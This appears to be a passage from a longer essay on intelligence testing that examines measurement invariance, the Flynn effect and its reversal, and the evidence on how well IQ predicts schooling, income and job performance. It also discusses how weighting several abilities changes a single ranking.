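To check a set of tests, researchers usually fit a factor model to each group and see how much of it is the same. For each test, the model gives a straight line:

expected mark = intercept + loading × ability

Ability is measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The loading here is the number of marks that each standard deviation of ability adds. The intercept is the expected mark of someone of average ability. Researchers add requirements one at a time, and each one allows more comparisons.

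| Level | What has to be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests go with which abilities | Only the general pattern of the results |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How widely people differ in the ability, and how closely it goes with other abilities |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average ability |

Suppose the expected mark on a vocabulary test is 20 + 4 × ability for coastal children and 20 + 2 × ability for inland children, with ability measured in standard deviations from the average. The loadings, 4 and 2, differ. A child one standard deviation above average can expect 24 marks on the coast and 22 inland. A child one standard deviation below average can expect 16 on the coast and 18 inland. The test therefore favours coastal children among the able and inland children among the weak.

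If the inland line is 17 + 4 × ability, only the intercepts differ. Every inland child scores 3 marks lower than an equally able coastal child. The test can still rank inland children against one another, but comparing the two groups' averages would be a mistake. If even the first level fails, no comparison of scores between the groups is possible, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, which applies these checks to a depression questionnaire.

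A test that passes all three levels of invariance can still be less reliable in one group, so that more of that group's members land on the wrong side of a cut-off by chance. Even when a difference in average ability is real, invariance doesn't show its cause, which could be better schools or food.

### Three points a decade

Test makers set the average IQ at 100 every time they norm a test, which hides any change between generations. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, found the change by comparing old norm samples with new ones. When the same people took an old test and its replacement, they usually scored higher on the old one, because the earlier sample had set an easier standard. Psychologists call this rise in scores the Flynn effect. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites two large meta-analyses that estimate it at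 about 3 IQ points per decade over the past century.

A gain of 3 points a decade comes to 30 points over a century, so the average adult of the 1920s would score about 70 by today's norms. If people really became more intelligent at that rate, half the adults of the 1920s were at or below the usual line for intellectual disability, which is hard to believe of a population that ran farms, railways and governments. Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) note in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* that Flynn himself did not think the gains necessarily reflected greater mental ability.

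The gains were also uneven. According to the same review, they were largest in fluid reasoning, especially on pattern puzzles, and in tests where people say what two things have in common. Flynn illustrated the second kind with dogs and rabbits. An American in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. Someone who gives the first answer may reason well without having learned at school that examiners want people to classify things.

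Researchers can use invariance to check whether a rise in ability could explain the gains. If only *g* rose, each test's scores would rise in proportion to its loading on *g*. With the loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 from the earlier example, a rise of half a standard deviation in *g* would add 6 points to vocabulary, just over 5 to number series and 4.5 to blocks. A rise in *g* alone could not produce a gain of 1 point in vocabulary and 9 in blocks.

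Real gains look more like the second case, though less extreme. *To g or Not to g?* analyses the scores of 1,187 children aged 7 to 15, who took three successive versions of the Wechsler children's test between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose more than the loadings predicted on the picture and puzzle subtests, and less than predicted on the verbal ones.

A common-cause model with several abilities might still fit, since reasoning could have risen faster than verbal ability. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, tested this more general model on five data sets, including Dutch adults' scores on the Wechsler test from 1967 and 1999, Dutch scores on an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and Dutch children's scores from 1982 and 1993. They found that the tests were not invariant between generations. On some but not all subtests, people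 with the same level of the underlying ability got different marks depending on their generation. Felix's regatta question also produces different marks for people of equal ability.

So at least part of the change in scores was not a change in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure, though those abilities may have risen too. Someone who thinks *g* is a common cause therefore can't conclude from the scores alone that people became more intelligent. For those who think *g* is an index, it did rise, but mostly because certain parts of it rose, and giving those parts less weight would make the rise smaller.

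### Brothers, old words and falling scores

In several countries scores have stopped rising or started to fall. A review cited in the Danish study found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Norway has some of the best evidence, because its armed forces have tested nearly every generation of young men.

According to one theory, the national average fell because low-scoring parents began to have larger families. If so, children from any given family would score as well as before, and brothers born ten years apart would show no decline. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, compared brothers among Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 and found both the rise and the later fall within families. In a shorter account, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*, they conclude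 that any genetic effects over the period were negligible, but leave open which part of the environment was responsible.

The cause could be something that changes how well the test measures ability, rather than the men's ability itself. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, examined the same Norwegian test, which has not changed since 1954. Scores rose until 1993, mainly because conscripts got better at pattern puzzles, and then fell, mainly because they got worse at the word and arithmetic questions. A change in general ability explained neither trend. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) gives two likely reasons for the fall: young people use digital tools for calculations, and some words in the test are out of date.

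Comparing brothers can't rule this out. If a word from 1954 is familiar to a man born in 1970 but strange to his brother born in 1982, the younger brother will score lower even if he reasons equally well. Both Norwegian findings can therefore be true, because the environment changed and one effect of that change was to make an old test work differently.

The American evidence is more mixed. Dworak and colleagues studied 394,378 adults who took a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Overall scores fell, as did scores on pattern puzzles and on letter and number series, but scores for mentally rotating shapes rose. Changes in verbal reasoning were smaller than the study's threshold of 0.02 standard deviations a year, or 3 IQ points a decade. The participants volunteered, mostly to learn about their personalities, and the kind of people who volunteer may have changed over the years. Dworak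 also warned against concluding that Americans are getting less intelligent. "It could just be that they're getting worse at taking tests," she said in Northwestern University's *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023).

*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) reports that the scores of air force applicants in Austria were still rising on most subtests between 1992 and 2016. In *No Age of Inattention*, Pietschnig and colleagues (2026) compared Austrian adults tested in 2025 with matched samples from the early 2000s on three tests of attention. On an IQ-like scale, scores rose by about 2 points for picking out relevant information, hardly changed for ignoring interference, and may have fallen by about 4 points for sustained attention.

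Some researchers think scores have begun to fall because people specialise more, so that ability in one area predicts ability in others less well. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) presents evidence that correlations between tests have weakened. The study of air force applicants found no meaningful weakening, so this explanation is unsettled too.

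### What to do with old norms

Old norms affect individual scores whether or not anyone's intelligence has changed. In the first example, the ten-year-olds in the norm sample averaged 32 marks, and a child with 40 got an IQ of 115. Suppose the sample is now twenty years old and scores have risen by 3 IQ points a decade. Today's ten-year-olds would average 35.2 marks, and the child's position among them would be

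100 + 15 × (40 − 35.2) / 8 = 109.

The usual remedy is to subtract 0.3 points for every year since the norms were collected. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends this when diagnosing intellectual disability. But the right correction depends on how fast scores are rising now, and the rise seems to have slowed in the United States. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) compares the scores of 186 people who took both the 2008 and 2024 versions of the Wechsler adult test, some starting with the old one and some with the new. The difference between their average scores implied a gain of only 1.2 points a decade. A second comparison, of 98 sixteen-year-olds who took the 2014 children's test and the new adult test, gave the same figure.

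If a person scored 74 on the older adult test in 2023, about 16 years after its publisher collected the norms, the usual correction lowers the score to 69, while a correction of 1.2 points a decade lowers it to 72. The two corrected scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff of 70 that some courts use.

The small sample, which Winter and colleagues list as a weakness, can't easily explain the result. Since the two adult tests correlate at 0.92, chance differences in who took part would typically shift the estimate by about 0.3 points a decade, far less than the gap between 1.2 and 3. A bigger worry is that one correction may not suit everyone. Dworak and colleagues describe a study of American adolescents by Platt and others, which found that fluid reasoning had risen by about 2.5 points a decade among high scorers and fallen by about 3.5 among low scorers. If that holds more widely, old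 norms are too strict for people who score near 70, and subtracting points from their scores makes the error worse.

### Tests without words

Psychologists have tried for a century to write tests that need no particular language or schooling. During the First World War, the US Army gave recruits who couldn't read English a test made of pictures and puzzles, with instructions in mime. In one part, they had to draw what was missing from each picture, such as the net on a tennis court or the horn on a phonograph. A recruit from a Sicilian village could easily fail both of these without any weakness in reasoning.

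Later test makers removed familiar objects as well. In 1938 the British psychologist John Raven published his Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern of abstract shapes. Raymond Cattell called his own pattern test "culture-free" in 1940 but later used the more modest term "culture fair". Such tests remove some obvious bias, since Felix can't lose marks for not knowing "regatta". But test takers still have to see that the shapes follow a rule, that the rule may run along the rows or down the columns, and that a stranger wants one particular answer. Children who have spent years with worksheets and diagrams have practised all this.

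The Flynn effect did the most to undermine these tests. Scores on pattern puzzles rose more across generations than scores for vocabulary and general knowledge, though they should have been the most stable if the puzzles were free of culture. Flynn reported that young Dutch men gained about 20 points on a version of Raven's test between 1952 and 1982. Unless Dutch men's reasoning improved that much in thirty years, the puzzles depend on something a society can teach unintentionally. If Dutch fathers and sons can differ this much, a gap of the same size between two countries is poor evidence of a difference in intelligence.

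Another approach was to keep everyday content but choose it more fairly. In the 1950s the American researchers Allison Davis and Kenneth Eells made a test of cartoons about ordinary problems, with no reading, hoping to remove the disadvantage of working-class children. Later studies found that the class gap remained about as large, and that the scores predicted schoolwork less well than those of conventional tests. This shows how hard it is to guess from the questions which ones put a group at a disadvantage. It doesn't show that the gap was a difference in ability, because a gap alone shows neither bias nor a difference in ability.

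### Thirty-one countries and a Kenyan village

Even if no test is culture-fair, people everywhere might have the same general factor. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, ran factor analyses on 97 existing sets of test results from 52,340 people in 31 countries outside the industrialised West. A single factor emerged in 71 of the sets. The other 26 produced several factors, and in 23 of those a single more general factor lay above them. On average the first factor accounted for 45.9% of the variation, about as much as in Western samples. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* found that the scores of 217 adults in Ecuador on 11 tests were all positively correlated.

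This is strong evidence that the positive manifold is not limited to Western countries. The results from the 26 samples are less impressive than they look, because one higher factor can nearly always account for correlated factors when an analysis finds only two or three. Finding a general factor in each country also does not show invariance, the match in loadings and intercepts needed to compare levels of ability between countries. Warne and Burningham acknowledge, in a passage that the annotation site Hypothesis (2019) reproduces, that their study "says nothing about the relative level of general cognitive ability in various societies".

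Their samples were also limited to the abilities that someone had chosen to test. Traditional Chinese and Zimbabwean ideas of intelligence include wisdom and social responsibility. *Academic and practical intelligence* reports that people in the United States and elsewhere tend to distinguish academic from practical intelligence.

In *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, Sternberg and colleagues (2001) tested locally useful knowledge in a village in western Kenya where most children have parasitic infections at any given time. They asked 85 children aged 12 to 15 about the natural herbal medicines that villagers use against illness, and also gave them conventional tests of intelligence and school achievement. Knowledge of the medicines had either a trivial or a significantly negative correlation with the conventional scores, even after the researchers controlled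 for the families' social and economic position. They suggest that villagers may see time spent on schoolwork as time taken from learning practical skills, and vice versa.

With 85 children, two unrelated tests will often show a correlation as far from zero as 0.2, so the true correlations behind the trivial ones could be modestly positive or negative. The study also covered only one village and one kind of knowledge. A defender of *g* can add that what children know about herbs depends on who has taught them. If every child had the same lessons, the good reasoners might well learn fastest, which would make the correlation positive. Riot IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests, argues that practical intelligence as Sternberg describes it is simply *g*, since mainstream definitions of intelligence already include making sense of one's surroundings and figuring out what to do.

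That reply would be stronger if supporters of *g* applied it to vocabulary too. A child's vocabulary also depends on who has taught her, yet test makers count it as evidence of intelligence. That is reasonable where nearly everyone goes to school, but in the Kenyan village a large English vocabulary may partly reflect whether a child's family steered her towards school. The two studies are compatible, because the tests psychologists usually give can correlate positively almost everywhere and still, in some places, leave out knowledge that takes intelligence to acquire and that people there value more.

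### Invariant, but of what?

Checks for invariance work by finding questions or tests that behave differently from the rest, so they can't detect a disadvantage that affects all of them in the same way. If an unfriendly, intimidating examiner lowered Felix's chances on every analogy equally, his results would look just like those of a slightly less able child. The same would be true of a group of children who took a test in their second language, if this lowered their scores on each part in proportion to its loading. Researchers can only find such a disadvantage by changing the conditions, for example by testing some of the children in their first language.

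Like consistent marking, invariance also doesn't show what a test measures. A test of how fast children can copy symbols might have the same structure, loadings and intercepts on the coast and inland, among girls and boys, and in 1990 and 2020, and still measure only copying speed. A reasoning test that passed every invariance check in Kenya and Norway could rank children in both countries by the same standard, but a Kenyan parent could not use the scores to decide which child to ask about a fever.

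## What the scores predict, and what prediction proves

IQ scores predict how people get on at school, at work and in later life, so they may help a school choose pupils or a company choose staff, even though they can't help a Kenyan parent decide which child to ask about a fever. Defenders of the tests often treat these predictions as their best evidence that the tests measure intelligence. But psychologists' estimates of how well the scores predict performance at work differ by a factor of two.

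### School, income and health

Intelligence test scores correlate most closely with schoolwork. In 2007 the psychologist Ian Deary and his colleagues compared the test scores of more than 70,000 English children at age 11 with their national examination results at 16. The general factor in the tests correlated 0.81 with the general factor in the examination results, and accounted for 59% of the variation in mathematics results but only 18% in art and design. Ordinary school grades are harder to predict. In 2015 Bettina Roth and her colleagues pooled 240 samples totalling about 105,000 pupils and estimated the correlation between intelligence and grades at 0.54 after statistical corrections.

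Income is much less predictable. In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze pooled studies that had followed more than 50,000 people into adulthood, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and income. Gottfredson's *Of what value is intelligence?* (2008) gives rough correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 for income, 0.6 for the level of education people reach, and about zero for happiness. She corrected her figures for the narrow range of people in many studies, and that correction matters a great deal in the dispute about jobs.

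The best evidence that scores predict health comes from studies of how long people live. In 2011 Catherine Calvin and her colleagues combined 16 studies of 1.1 million people in total, mostly men, who had taken an intelligence test when young. Each extra 15 IQ points was associated with a 24% lower risk of dying during the years studied.

### What a correlation says about two people

Suppose an employer picks two workers at random. If test scores and job performance both follow the bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that the worker with the higher score also does the job better is

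1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where arcsin(r) is the angle whose sine is r, in radians. To see why, subtract the second worker's score from the first's, and do the same with their performance. Plot these two differences for many pairs of workers and stretch the cloud of points until it is round. The pairs in which the higher scorer also performs better now fill two opposite slices, each 90° + arcsin(r) wide. When r is 0.31, arcsin(r) is 18°, so the slices cover 216 of the 360 degrees, or 60%.

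An employer would rank 67% of pairs correctly with a correlation of 0.51 and 56% with a correlation of 0.20, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. Even at 0.51, the employer would be wrong about one pair in three.

Small correlations are more useful to someone who makes many decisions. If a company hires the higher-scoring half of its applicants and the correlation is 0.31, its hires will perform 0.25 standard deviations better than the average applicant. The difference rises to 0.41 if the correlation is 0.51.

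### How 0.28 became 0.51

In 1998 the American psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (Richardson and Norgate, 2015), they also claimed that the American economy would save $80 billion a year if employers chose everyone by such tests. The 0.51 came from Hunter's earlier analysis of studies by the US Employment Service, which had tested workers with its General Aptitude Test Battery. The studies he used for this figure covered jobs of medium complexity, and their average observed correlation was only 0.28 before two corrections raised it to 0.51.

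The first correction was for unreliable ratings. "Performance" nearly always meant a supervisor's opinion, and two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which hides part of any real link between scores and performance. Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60 for the ratings and divided 0.28 by √0.60, which gives 0.36. A National Academy of Sciences committee preferred 0.80, which would give 0.31. Some psychologists object to treating all disagreement between supervisors as error, since one may care about speed and another about helpfulness.

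The second correction was for restricted range. Researchers can only rate the people a company hired, who usually vary less in ability than the full group of applicants. Suppose IQs and performance ratings both have a standard deviation of 10 among the workers hired, and the correlation between them is 0.25.

- Each extra IQ point then goes with 0.25 of a rating point. The variation in ratings is 10 × 10 = 100, of which IQ accounts for 6.25 and everything else for 93.75.
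- Among the applicants, IQs have a standard deviation of 15. If a point of IQ is worth as much among those the company rejected, the part that goes with IQ rises to (0.25 × 15)² = 14.06. The other part stays at 93.75.
- IQ now accounts for 14.06 out of 107.81, or 13%. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36.

An observed 0.25 has therefore become 0.36 because the applicants' scores have 1.5 times the spread of the workers'. If the applicants' standard deviation had been 11, the same steps would have given 0.27. In general, with U for the applicants' spread divided by the workers', the corrected correlation is

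U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Nobody disputes the formula, but it requires a value for U, and most studies never recorded how widely the applicants' scores varied. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled the workers from all the jobs, used them to estimate the spread of scores in the whole workforce, and treated everyone in it as a possible applicant for every job. This gave him a ratio of 1.5. With that ratio, the formula raises 0.36 to 0.50, almost exactly the figure Schmidt and Hunter made famous.

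### The re-estimate and the replies

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that a ratio of 1.5 is implausible. About 80% of the Employment Service's studies tested people who already had their jobs, and in the others the employers never saw the scores. Because no company had used the test to hire, hiring could have narrowed the range of scores only indirectly, if companies had used something else correlated with ability, such as an interview.

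Indirect narrowing is usually slight. If a company hires the top 30% of applicants by a method that correlates 0.50 with the test, the spread of test scores falls by a tenth. To produce Hunter's ratio, companies would typically have needed a method that correlated at least 0.80 with the test, and would have had to reject nearly all applicants. Sackett and colleagues found no common hiring method with a correlation much above 0.50. In a later series of 264 studies with the same battery, the ratio was only 1.06.

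They therefore dropped the correction for range and kept the one for unreliable ratings. They averaged the two American series with a European and a British collection of studies and got 0.31. They admit that this may be slightly too low without the range correction, but they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, now ranked first among methods of choosing staff.

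Hunter's defenders have several replies. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* puts the unrestricted spread of ability test scores at about 1.43 times the spread among workers. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, point out that unemployment offices used the battery to steer people towards all kinds of work, so the whole workforce was a reasonable comparison. They also cite clerical studies in which the observed correlation was 0.23 in those that tested applicants and 0.21 in those that tested existing staff. We would expect a bigger difference if the range had been much narrower in one kind of study.

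The two nearly equal correlations are good evidence that the range was about as narrow in both kinds of study, but they don't show how narrow it was. Estimates for the Employment Service's own battery vary widely. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, contrast Hunter's figure for the workers' spread, 67% of the unrestricted spread, with a 2014 estimate of 88%. Here is what each ratio does to the same 0.36:

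| Source of the ratio | Applicants' spread ÷ workers' spread | Corrected correlation | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.00 | 0.36 | 62% |
| Later series of 264 studies | 1.06 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 2014 estimate | 1.14 | 0.40 | 63% |
| *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* | 1.43 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Hunter | 1.50 | 0.50 | 67% |

The right ratio also depends on the purpose of the correlation. A law firm wants to know how much a test would help it choose among its applicants. If they all have law degrees, universities have already done much of the sorting, and the test can't add that benefit again. A psychologist may want to know how closely ability is related to performance in the whole population, in which case the spread of scores across the workforce is more relevant. But the psychologist then has to assume that a point of IQ matters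 as much to performance among people who have never worked in law as it does among lawyers.

Newer data have lowered the estimate again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The observed correlation was 0.16, and corrections raised it to 0.22. At a correlation of 0.22, the higher scorer of two people has a 57% chance of doing better. Cucina and Hayes find this decline paradoxical, because work has become more complicated, so ability ought to matter more.

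Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep fall, even before any correction. They attribute it to the spread of education: employers now ask for degrees, so applicants for a given job are more alike in ability than they used to be. Correcting for range restriction now makes little difference in about three-quarters of cases. On this account, ability may matter as much as ever, but an employer who already demands a degree learns less from a test. The argument continues, and several of Hunter's defenders have since written *In defence of cognitive ability testing* together (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). For an employer hiring today and judging staff by supervisors' ratings, a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 seems the safest estimate.

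### Poor ratings and familiar questions

Even a correlation of 0.51 would not prove that the tests measure intelligence, because what it shows depends on what the ratings measure. Richardson and Norgate collect evidence that supervisors' ratings are a weak measure of job performance, since height, good looks and ethnic background all affect them. In one analysis of salespeople, general ability correlated 0.40 with supervisors' ratings and 0.04 with sales. If that result is typical, the tests may partly predict how well people impress their supervisors.

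Cucina and Hayes also distrust the ratings, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that poor ratings make the tests look less predictive than they are. They reanalysed studies in which workers did parts of their job while someone scored the result. Ability correlated 0.49 with these hands-on tests (11 samples, 3,281 people) but only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings (12 samples, 3,605 people). They corrected both figures for unreliability but not for range restriction.

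The hands-on results are better evidence than sales, which also depend on the district and the product. They weaken the suspicion that IQ tests predict only a supervisor's good opinion. However, a hands-on test, like an IQ test, shows what people can do for an hour with an examiner watching. Supervisors see how people work on an ordinary day, when someone who works well under observation may do little.

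Schoolwork is too much like the test to be a good criterion. Binet and his successors chose questions with the classroom in mind, and the tests still require the kinds of language and reasoning that schools teach. Richardson and Norgate conclude that the two are "merely different versions of the same test". School results also help determine who gets which job, so the correlation between test scores and occupation may partly reflect the correlation between test scores and school results.

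That is overstated, since a child can take an IQ test at 11 and an exam at 16 in a subject she hadn't started when she took the test. But a vocabulary test would predict English marks whether it measured a general capacity to reason or just the number of words a child had learned, so the strength of the correlation doesn't show which it measures. This doesn't matter to a school that only wants to find pupils who will need help, which was all Binet promised.

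### Simple jobs and complicated ones

Gottfredson argues from how the correlation varies between jobs, which is a better argument than the size of any one correlation. She thinks questions test intelligence better when they are more complex, meaning that people have to combine more information, deal with more that is irrelevant, and infer more. If so, the scores should predict performance better in complex jobs than in simple ones. She reports that the correlation rises from about 0.2 in routine factory and service jobs to 0.5 in much clerical and craft work, and to nearly 0.8 in top executive and professional jobs.

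Cronbach and Meehl would have approved of this kind of evidence, because rival explanations imply different patterns. If a high score mainly reflected a willingness to sit still and follow instructions, it should predict performance best in closely supervised routine work.

The pattern is less clear than her figures suggest, as they include the disputed correction for range. Richardson and Norgate compare the older and newer studies with the Employment Service's battery. These are the observed correlations, before any correction:

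| Type of job | Examples | Older studies | Newer studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up precision work | Machinist, cabinetmaker | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Feeding and unloading machines | Cannery worker, shrimp picker | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Other jobs, high complexity | Biologist, food shop manager | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Other jobs, medium complexity | Car mechanic, high school teacher | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Other jobs, low complexity | Assembler, forklift driver | 0.20 | 0.18 |

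In the last three rows the correlation rises with complexity in both periods, so the corrections did not create the pattern. But in the newer studies it rises only from 0.18 to 0.25, and in the first two rows the newer correlations move in the opposite direction. Richardson and Norgate call the newer correlations remarkably uniform, but Salgado and Moscoso examined 630 samples from the same battery and found that complexity did matter.

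Complicated jobs differ from simple ones in other ways. Richardson and Norgate suggest that people in complicated jobs have better conditions and so work closer to their best, and that they more often share a social background with whoever rates them. Both differences could strengthen the correlation even if the work needed no extra reasoning. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare harder and easier tasks within the same job, with the same supervisor. For now, the pattern supports Gottfredson's interpretation, but not strongly.

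### Parents' income and siblings

Parents' income also predicts children's marks, their later earnings and how long they live. Strenze concluded that intelligence was not an overwhelmingly better predictor of success than parents' social and economic position. A school could rank its pupils by their parents' income and pick out future high earners better than chance. On the thin view, parents' income would be a valid test for earnings, but no one would say it measures how well a child reasons.

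Family advantages could also help explain why IQ predicts later success. Well-off parents can buy books and tutoring, which may raise a child's score, and later pay for university or find the child a first job. Suppose parents' income correlates 0.3 with a child's IQ and 0.3 with the child's adult income. Even if IQ had no effect on income, the child's IQ and adult income would then correlate 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, nearly half of the 0.2 that Strenze found.

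Researchers can check whether family background explains these predictions by comparing people whose parents were about equally well off, usually by statistical adjustment. In 2009 a team that included Paul Sackett did this for the SAT, an American college admission test that resembles an IQ test in many ways. The test's correlation with college grades fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. Calvin and her colleagues likewise found that adjusting for childhood social background made little difference to the link between intelligence and survival, though adjusting for people's own education cut it by about half.

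The last result is hard to interpret. Education may be a separate advantage that tends to accompany intelligence, or it may be how intelligence keeps people healthy, in which case adjusting for education removes part of intelligence's effect. Adjusting for parents' income can also remove too little of the influence of family background, since one year's income is a rough guide to how a family lives.

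Siblings allow a better comparison because they grew up with the same parents and mostly the same money. In *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray had argued that IQ matters more for success in America than parents' social position does. In 1995 Sanders Korenman and Christopher Winship checked this by comparing siblings in the survey the book relied on. Siblings with higher scores still did better, by about as much as Herrnstein and Murray had estimated. But the book had measured family background crudely, and with better measures Korenman and Winship found that background was at least as important as IQ.

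So parents' income can't be the whole reason the scores predict success. Siblings still differ in confidence, health and persistence, any of which might raise both a test score and a salary. Richardson and Norgate cite a correlation of −0.33 between test anxiety and test performance. They also cite a 2011 study in which Angela Duckworth and her colleagues found that the scores predicted later outcomes less well, especially outside education, after allowing for how hard people had tried on the test.

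Gottfredson's comparison of jobs is some evidence that the scores measure more than effort and calm, which should matter in a cannery as well as in a laboratory. But it can't show that the scores reflect a single attribute. A biologist has to read, calculate, remember and plan, while a cannery worker usually needs fewer of these abilities. An index that added up several separate abilities would therefore also predict performance best in the most complicated jobs.

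## Turning several abilities into one ranking

Anyone who combines several abilities into one index has to decide how much each ability counts. The table shows three people's scores, each on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| | Verbal | Spatial | Memory | Average with equal weights | Average with verbal counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 130 | 95 | 105 | 110.0 | 115.0 |
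| Ben | 108 | 118 | 106 | 110.7 | 110.0 |
| Cy | 100 | 112 | 121 | 111.0 | 108.3 |

With equal weights, the order is Cy, Ben, Ana. Doubling the verbal weight reverses that order, and doubling the spatial weight puts Ben first. The choice of weights can therefore put any of the three first, even though their answers stay the same.

A ranking based on equal weights still depends on how the test maker has divided up the abilities. If a test has two verbal parts, one spatial part and one memory part, equal weights count verbal ability twice, and Ana ranks first.

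### Ahead on everything

One person dominates another if they score higher on every ability, and they then rank higher whatever the weights. Suppose a fourth person, Dee, scores 98, 94 and 104. Ana, Ben and Cy all beat her on every ability, so all three rank above her. When neither person dominates the other, the order depends on the weights, because someone who leads on even one ability will rank higher if that ability counts for enough.

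Dominance gives only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Here it puts Dee below the other three but doesn't rank those three against one another. A single score ranks or ties every pair, so it adds more when dominance leaves more pairs unranked.

We can work this out for a simple case. Suppose k abilities follow the bell curve and all correlate 0.5 with one another. Each score then behaves like the sum of two independent parts with the same spread: a part that is the same for all of a person's abilities, and a part that belongs to one ability alone. (This is only arithmetic, and it holds whatever makes the abilities correlate.) Pick two people at random and subtract the second person's parts from the first's. Call the difference in the shared part c and the differences in the separate parts u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₖ. The first person leads on ability i when

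c + uᵢ > 0, or in other words uᵢ > −c

She leads on every ability when −c is smaller than all the u's. The k + 1 numbers −c, u₁, …, uₖ are independent and come from the same bell curve centred on zero, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that −c is the smallest is therefore 1/(k + 1). The second person has the same chance of leading on everything, so one of the two dominates the other in

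2/(k + 1)

of pairs. That is 67% of pairs for two abilities, 50% for three and 18% for ten. If three abilities were unrelated, it would be only 25%, so the positive manifold makes people much easier to rank. Even so, a class of thirty has 435 pairs of pupils, and with three abilities the weights would decide about half of them.

Dominance is a strict standard, though. If Dee's verbal score rose from 98 to 109, she would be one point ahead of Ben on verbal ability, and he would no longer dominate her. But hardly anyone would find the two difficult to compare, because he would still be 24 points ahead on spatial ability and 2 ahead on memory.

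### Why the weights usually matter little

Defenders of a single score can reply that the example of Ana, Ben and Cy is unusual. When abilities correlate, people who do well with one set of weights mostly do well with another. Take three abilities that all correlate 0.5, and compare the plain total with a total that counts one ability twice. If each ability has a variance of 1, the totals have variances of 6 and 11. Their covariance, which is the correlation before we divide by the two spreads, is 8. The correlation between the totals is therefore

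8 / √(6 × 11) = 0.985

Switching from one total to the other reverses the order of only about 6% of pairs of people. On an IQ scale, the switch moves a typical person by 2.6 points, less than the 3.4-point standard error of a test with a reliability of 0.95. So for most people, chance on the day of the test affects the score more than the choice between these weights.

The statistician Howard Wainer argued in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind* (1976) that when several measures are used to predict an outcome, equal weights are nearly as accurate as the best possible ones. He recommended scoring each measure so that higher scores go with better outcomes, putting the measures on the same scale and adding them up. Equal weights can predict better for new people than weights calculated from a sample, because calculated weights also fit chance patterns in that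 sample. Wainer also cites a theorem that Samuel Wilks proved in 1938, which implies that with enough positively correlated measures, almost any weights give the same prediction. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables Does Not Matter* (1998) applies the theorem to choosing people from the top of a list down, and concludes that changing the weights barely changes the order.

Even small changes in a ranking matter to people near the cut-off. If a school has 100 places for 1,000 applicants and doubles the weight of one of the three abilities, about 12 children lose their places to others. The average quality of the intake, which is what Wainer's argument is about, may hardly change.

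People with uneven scores also move more than others when the weights change. On an IQ scale, doubling the verbal weight raises Ana from 112 to 118 and lowers Cy from 113 to 110, while someone who scored 110 on all three abilities would stay at 112. Ana and Cy change places because they started close together and have opposite strengths.

The argument also assumes that the abilities correlate positively. If two abilities correlate 0.5, doubling the weight of one reverses the order of about 6% of pairs of people, but if they correlate −0.5, it reverses 17%. In the Kenyan village where knowledge of herbal medicines went with lower scores on some conventional tests, the weights could affect the ranking a good deal. Leaving abilities out has a larger effect than adjusting their weights. Even with correlations of 0.5, ranking people by verbal ability alone puts about 20% of pairs in a different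 order from ranking them by all three abilities.

### Less alike at the top

Spearman suggested in 1927 that scores on different mental tests correlate less closely among more able people, an idea now called his law of diminishing returns. If he was right, a total score describes high scorers less well, and they are the people selective schools and employers most want to rank.

In 1989, Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found that correlations between the parts of two Wechsler tests were more than twice as large in low-IQ groups as in high-IQ groups, according to Detterman, Thompson and Plomin. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) pooled 408 studies from a century of research and confirmed that the correlations fall as ability rises.

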